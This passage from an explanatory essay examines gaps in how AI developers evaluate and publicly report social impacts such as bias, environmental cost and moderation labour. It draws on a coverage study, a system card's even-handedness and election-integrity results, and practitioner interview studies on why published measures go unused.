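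Developers' evaluations scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a release report that did not cover privacy scored 0 for privacy, while outside studies seem to be scored only on the impacts they examined. The study's quarterly figures imply that release reports alone averaged about 0.56, or about 1.7 counting only the impacts each report covered. (The 0.77 probably includes evaluations that developers published later, which tended to be more detailed.) Slightly more than half of the gap between release reports and outside evaluations therefore comes from impacts that release reports left out, and the rest from less detailed descriptions of the impacts they covered.

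| Impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Outside evaluations in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harm | 67.2% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65.1% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 82.8% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 53.8% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 91.9% | 0 |

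The average release report covered 2.3 of the seven impacts. Outside evaluators covered some of the impacts that the reports omitted, but about half of their evaluations concerned sensitive content, and they focused on popular models from the United States and China. Outside evaluators can test a chatbot for stereotypes if they have access to it, but only the developer and its contractors know how many people labelled the training data and what those workers earned.

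Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. Averaged by year, their quarterly scores for environmental costs were 1.7 in 2022, 0.6 in both 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. The score for bias fell from 0.9 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2025. They also found declines within individual companies, so the fall is not due only to new companies that publish little. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest release in the study.

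The decline was uneven. The average across all seven impacts fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third, when the score for bias reached 1.09. Only 11 models came out that quarter, too few to establish a recovery.

### Two evaluations in a recent system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 2026, is an example of what readers can learn when a company does report. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists two newer models released since then, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor, Opus 5, and that its election integrity results were slightly lower "but within the margin of error".

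The table separates what the summary states from what a reader has to infer. The inferences are only examples, and later sections of the card describe the evaluations in more detail.

| Step | Political even-handedness | Election integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Stated: how even-handed the model is on political prompts | Named but not described. Inferred: how often the model refuses to help deceive voters |
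| Criterion | Stated: a comparison with Opus 5. Inferred: what level is acceptable | Stated: a comparison with Opus 5. Inferred: what level is acceptable |
| Hazard | Inferred: the model systematically favours one side | Inferred: the model helps someone mislead voters |
| Harm | Inferred: users form political views from slanted answers | Inferred: a voter believes a false polling date and misses the election |

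Comparing a model with its predecessor shows whether a result has improved, but not whether either model is good enough. In an earlier post, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants the model to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. This makes the meaning of political even-handedness much clearer, but a buyer would still have to decide how far a model may fall short of the ideal.

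An even-handedness score alone does not show whether a model's uneven answers consistently favour one side. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's even-handedness ratings as 94% for its own Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. If an evaluator compares 1,000 pairs of answers to opposing political requests and finds 940 even-handed, the model scores 94% whether the other 60 favour the left and the right equally often or all favour the same party. The model has a consistent political slant only in the second case.

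The score also depends on the grader. Anthropic used Claude to grade the answers and then had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders were applying different ideas of even-handedness, which is a problem of construct validity.

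For election integrity, "within the margin of error" means that the test could not reliably distinguish the two models, which is not very reassuring when the test is small. If the old model handles 97 of 100 requests correctly and the new one handles 94, failures have doubled, but the difference is still within the margin of error.

In the same summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in longer test conversations about tracking and surveillance. That category could include conversations with someone who wants to track a partner's movements, and the review of 791 published measures found none for that kind of abuse. Companies may therefore test for hazards that the research literature has neglected.

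### What a missing report can and cannot show

The coverage study relies on public documents, so it cannot establish how many evaluations developers carried out. A company that tested a model for bias but kept the results private would get the same 0 as a company that never tested.

Developers publish some results months after releasing a model. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and the model's fairness results became public a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.0 appeared between six months and a year and a half after release. The companies may already have had these results at launch, but customers who chose a model then had to do so without them.

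Reuel and colleagues supplemented the documents with ten interviews. They describe the interviewees as representatives of model developers, although their list includes two people at universities and one at a civil society organisation. An employee of a for-profit company said the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing to avoid looking bad. This would explain why companies do not report results they already have, but one person's account cannot show how common the practice is.

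### Why practitioners set published measures aside

Other interviews confirm that companies run tests the public never sees. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluated systems built on language models. Six worked at big technology companies, three at AI startups, two at large companies in other industries and one at a nonprofit. The interviews took place between June and August 2024 and covered the practitioners' experience with published instruments, such as datasets, benchmarks and software that detects toxic text.

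The participants knew many of these instruments, but no more than two had used any one of them. Five said they had been unable to use any.

Many of the participants' objections concerned validity. The designers of an instrument often had not clearly defined the concept they wanted to measure. One participant examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of its samples merely contained words about gender. Another found rows that made no sense in every public benchmark, and began to doubt the benchmarks as a whole. Half of the participants were uncomfortable using public test data under any circumstances, because a model may have been trained on the questions. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so an evaluator cannot easily tell whether a good score reflects good behaviour or memorised answers.

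Even a valid instrument may not suit the product. All 12 participants had rejected instruments that were not specific enough to their needs. One team had to write its own tests for workplace situations because the available ones covered ordinary chat. Several participants also found the results hard to interpret. One had a number but no criterion for answering the question "when will this number become problematic?"

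Participants had practical problems even with instruments they thought might be useful. A company that had promised to keep customers' data private could not send the data to an outside tool. Licences prevented some teams from using public datasets, and others had no time to search for an instrument, so they built their own. A benchmark with thousands of questions did not suit one organisation, which wanted about 30 test cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing. Some participants also had little incentive to measure representational harm, compared with harms such as poor service.

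Researchers can define their concepts more carefully and publish evidence that an instrument works, but they cannot change a company's contracts or give its staff more time. Harvey and colleagues recommend instruments that practitioners can modify and run on their own computers, which would help with specificity and security. But practitioners who modify an instrument need to check its validity again, and their results may no longer be comparable with anyone else's.

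The sample probably overrepresents people who had struggled with published instruments. The researchers cold-emailed 73 practitioners and interviewed only one of them, and some people declined because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews therefore identify real obstacles but don't show what share of companies face them.

### Risk assessment before ChatGPT

Many of these obstacles predate the current generation of chatbots. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. Four of the companies were large multinationals, and interviewees from four of the six reported formal ethics reviews.

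The participants had no common definition of social and ethical risk. Some thought of harm to users or marginalised communities, while others looked for breaches of the company's AI principles or violations of human rights. An assessment usually began with a list of possible harms, which staff compiled by reading about similar technologies and imagining the best and worst outcomes. Engineers then tested the system, for instance by comparing its performance across groups or trying to provoke bad outputs. One engineer described these tests as "bespoke for every project". Some managers also reviewed how product teams worked and what their goals were.

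The interviewer briefly introduced failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and STPA and asked for first impressions. Participants thought both would bring structure to a disorderly process. They found FMEA similar to what they already did. They liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they could lose, and that it places the model among other systems and institutions.

They also doubted that either method would fit a fast-moving company. Product teams earned recognition for launches, ethics reviews were sometimes optional, and the people who found a problem often lacked the authority to fix it. STPA would require more training and more cooperation between teams, and some participants wanted evidence of its results before investing in it. Others worried that a diagram of control and feedback would oversimplify social life.

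Uncertainty was a particular problem for FMEA, in which the analyst rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection and multiplies the three ratings. One researcher said that people often cannot tell whether a future risk is 10% or 90% likely. If a failure rates 8 for severity and 5 for detection, a likelihood rating of 1 gives a priority score of 40 and a rating of 9 gives 360, so a guess about likelihood could put the same failure near the bottom or the top of the list.

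None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, and they discussed each method for only about ten minutes. Their comments are therefore better evidence of how their companies worked than of how well FMEA or STPA would perform. Safety engineering methods for AI have also developed since then, partly through the lead author's later work on STPA.

### Competing explanations for the gaps

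A shortage of staff and time is one explanation with direct support. In the coverage study, an interviewee at a nonprofit cited a lack of research staff, and another said designing new evaluation frameworks was very time-consuming. In 2022, a research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product. But this shortage does not easily explain why reporting on environmental impact fell after 2022, since developers had already shown they could do it.

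Convenience helps explain which hazards companies choose to evaluate. An interviewee at a startup said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most other impacts, and release reports also covered it most often. Some of Harvey and colleagues' participants gave low priority to harms they did not know how to reduce. But many participants had rejected free public benchmarks, a convenient option, because they did not trust them or found them unsuitable, so convenience is not the only factor.

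There is also evidence that developers lack data from deployment. Practitioners in Rismani and colleagues' 2022 interviews struggled to find test data that resembled the people who would use a product, and often lacked information about users' social groups. After launch, they had no rigorous way to find harms unless users, journalists or auditors reported them. The problem is worse for foundation model developers, who may know little about the products other companies build with their models. Even energy use can be hard to trace, because some computing providers will not reveal where their data centres are.

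Commercial incentives are the most broadly supported explanation, with evidence from all three sets of interviews. One interviewee in the coverage study said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said their company played down bias because of the political climate. Another said businesses concentrate on toxic content because it threatens their reputation more than bias or unequal performance does. In 2022, an ethics analyst said the work brought in no revenue and could delay a launch. These accounts fit the fall in environmental reporting better than cost does. However, most of the interviewees evaluate AI systems for a living and may overestimate how much their employers neglect such work. None of the studies compared companies with different incentives.

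The most sympathetic explanation for the gaps in reporting is that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and the interviews support this too. The same stereotype may matter in a hiring tool and never appear in a coding assistant. But this uncertainty cannot explain why developers don't report facts that don't depend on how a model is used. Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of reporting on labour partly to a lack of reliable methods, yet a company does not need a new method to publish how many moderators it employs and what it pays them. Their paper's appendix also lists existing standards for fair working conditions.

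The remedy depends on which explanation applies. Companies already have information about energy use and moderators' pay, or could get it from their suppliers, so a law requiring them to publish it would address that gap. Requiring every developer to report a bias score would produce more reports, but developers could comply most easily by running the public benchmarks that practitioners have already rejected.
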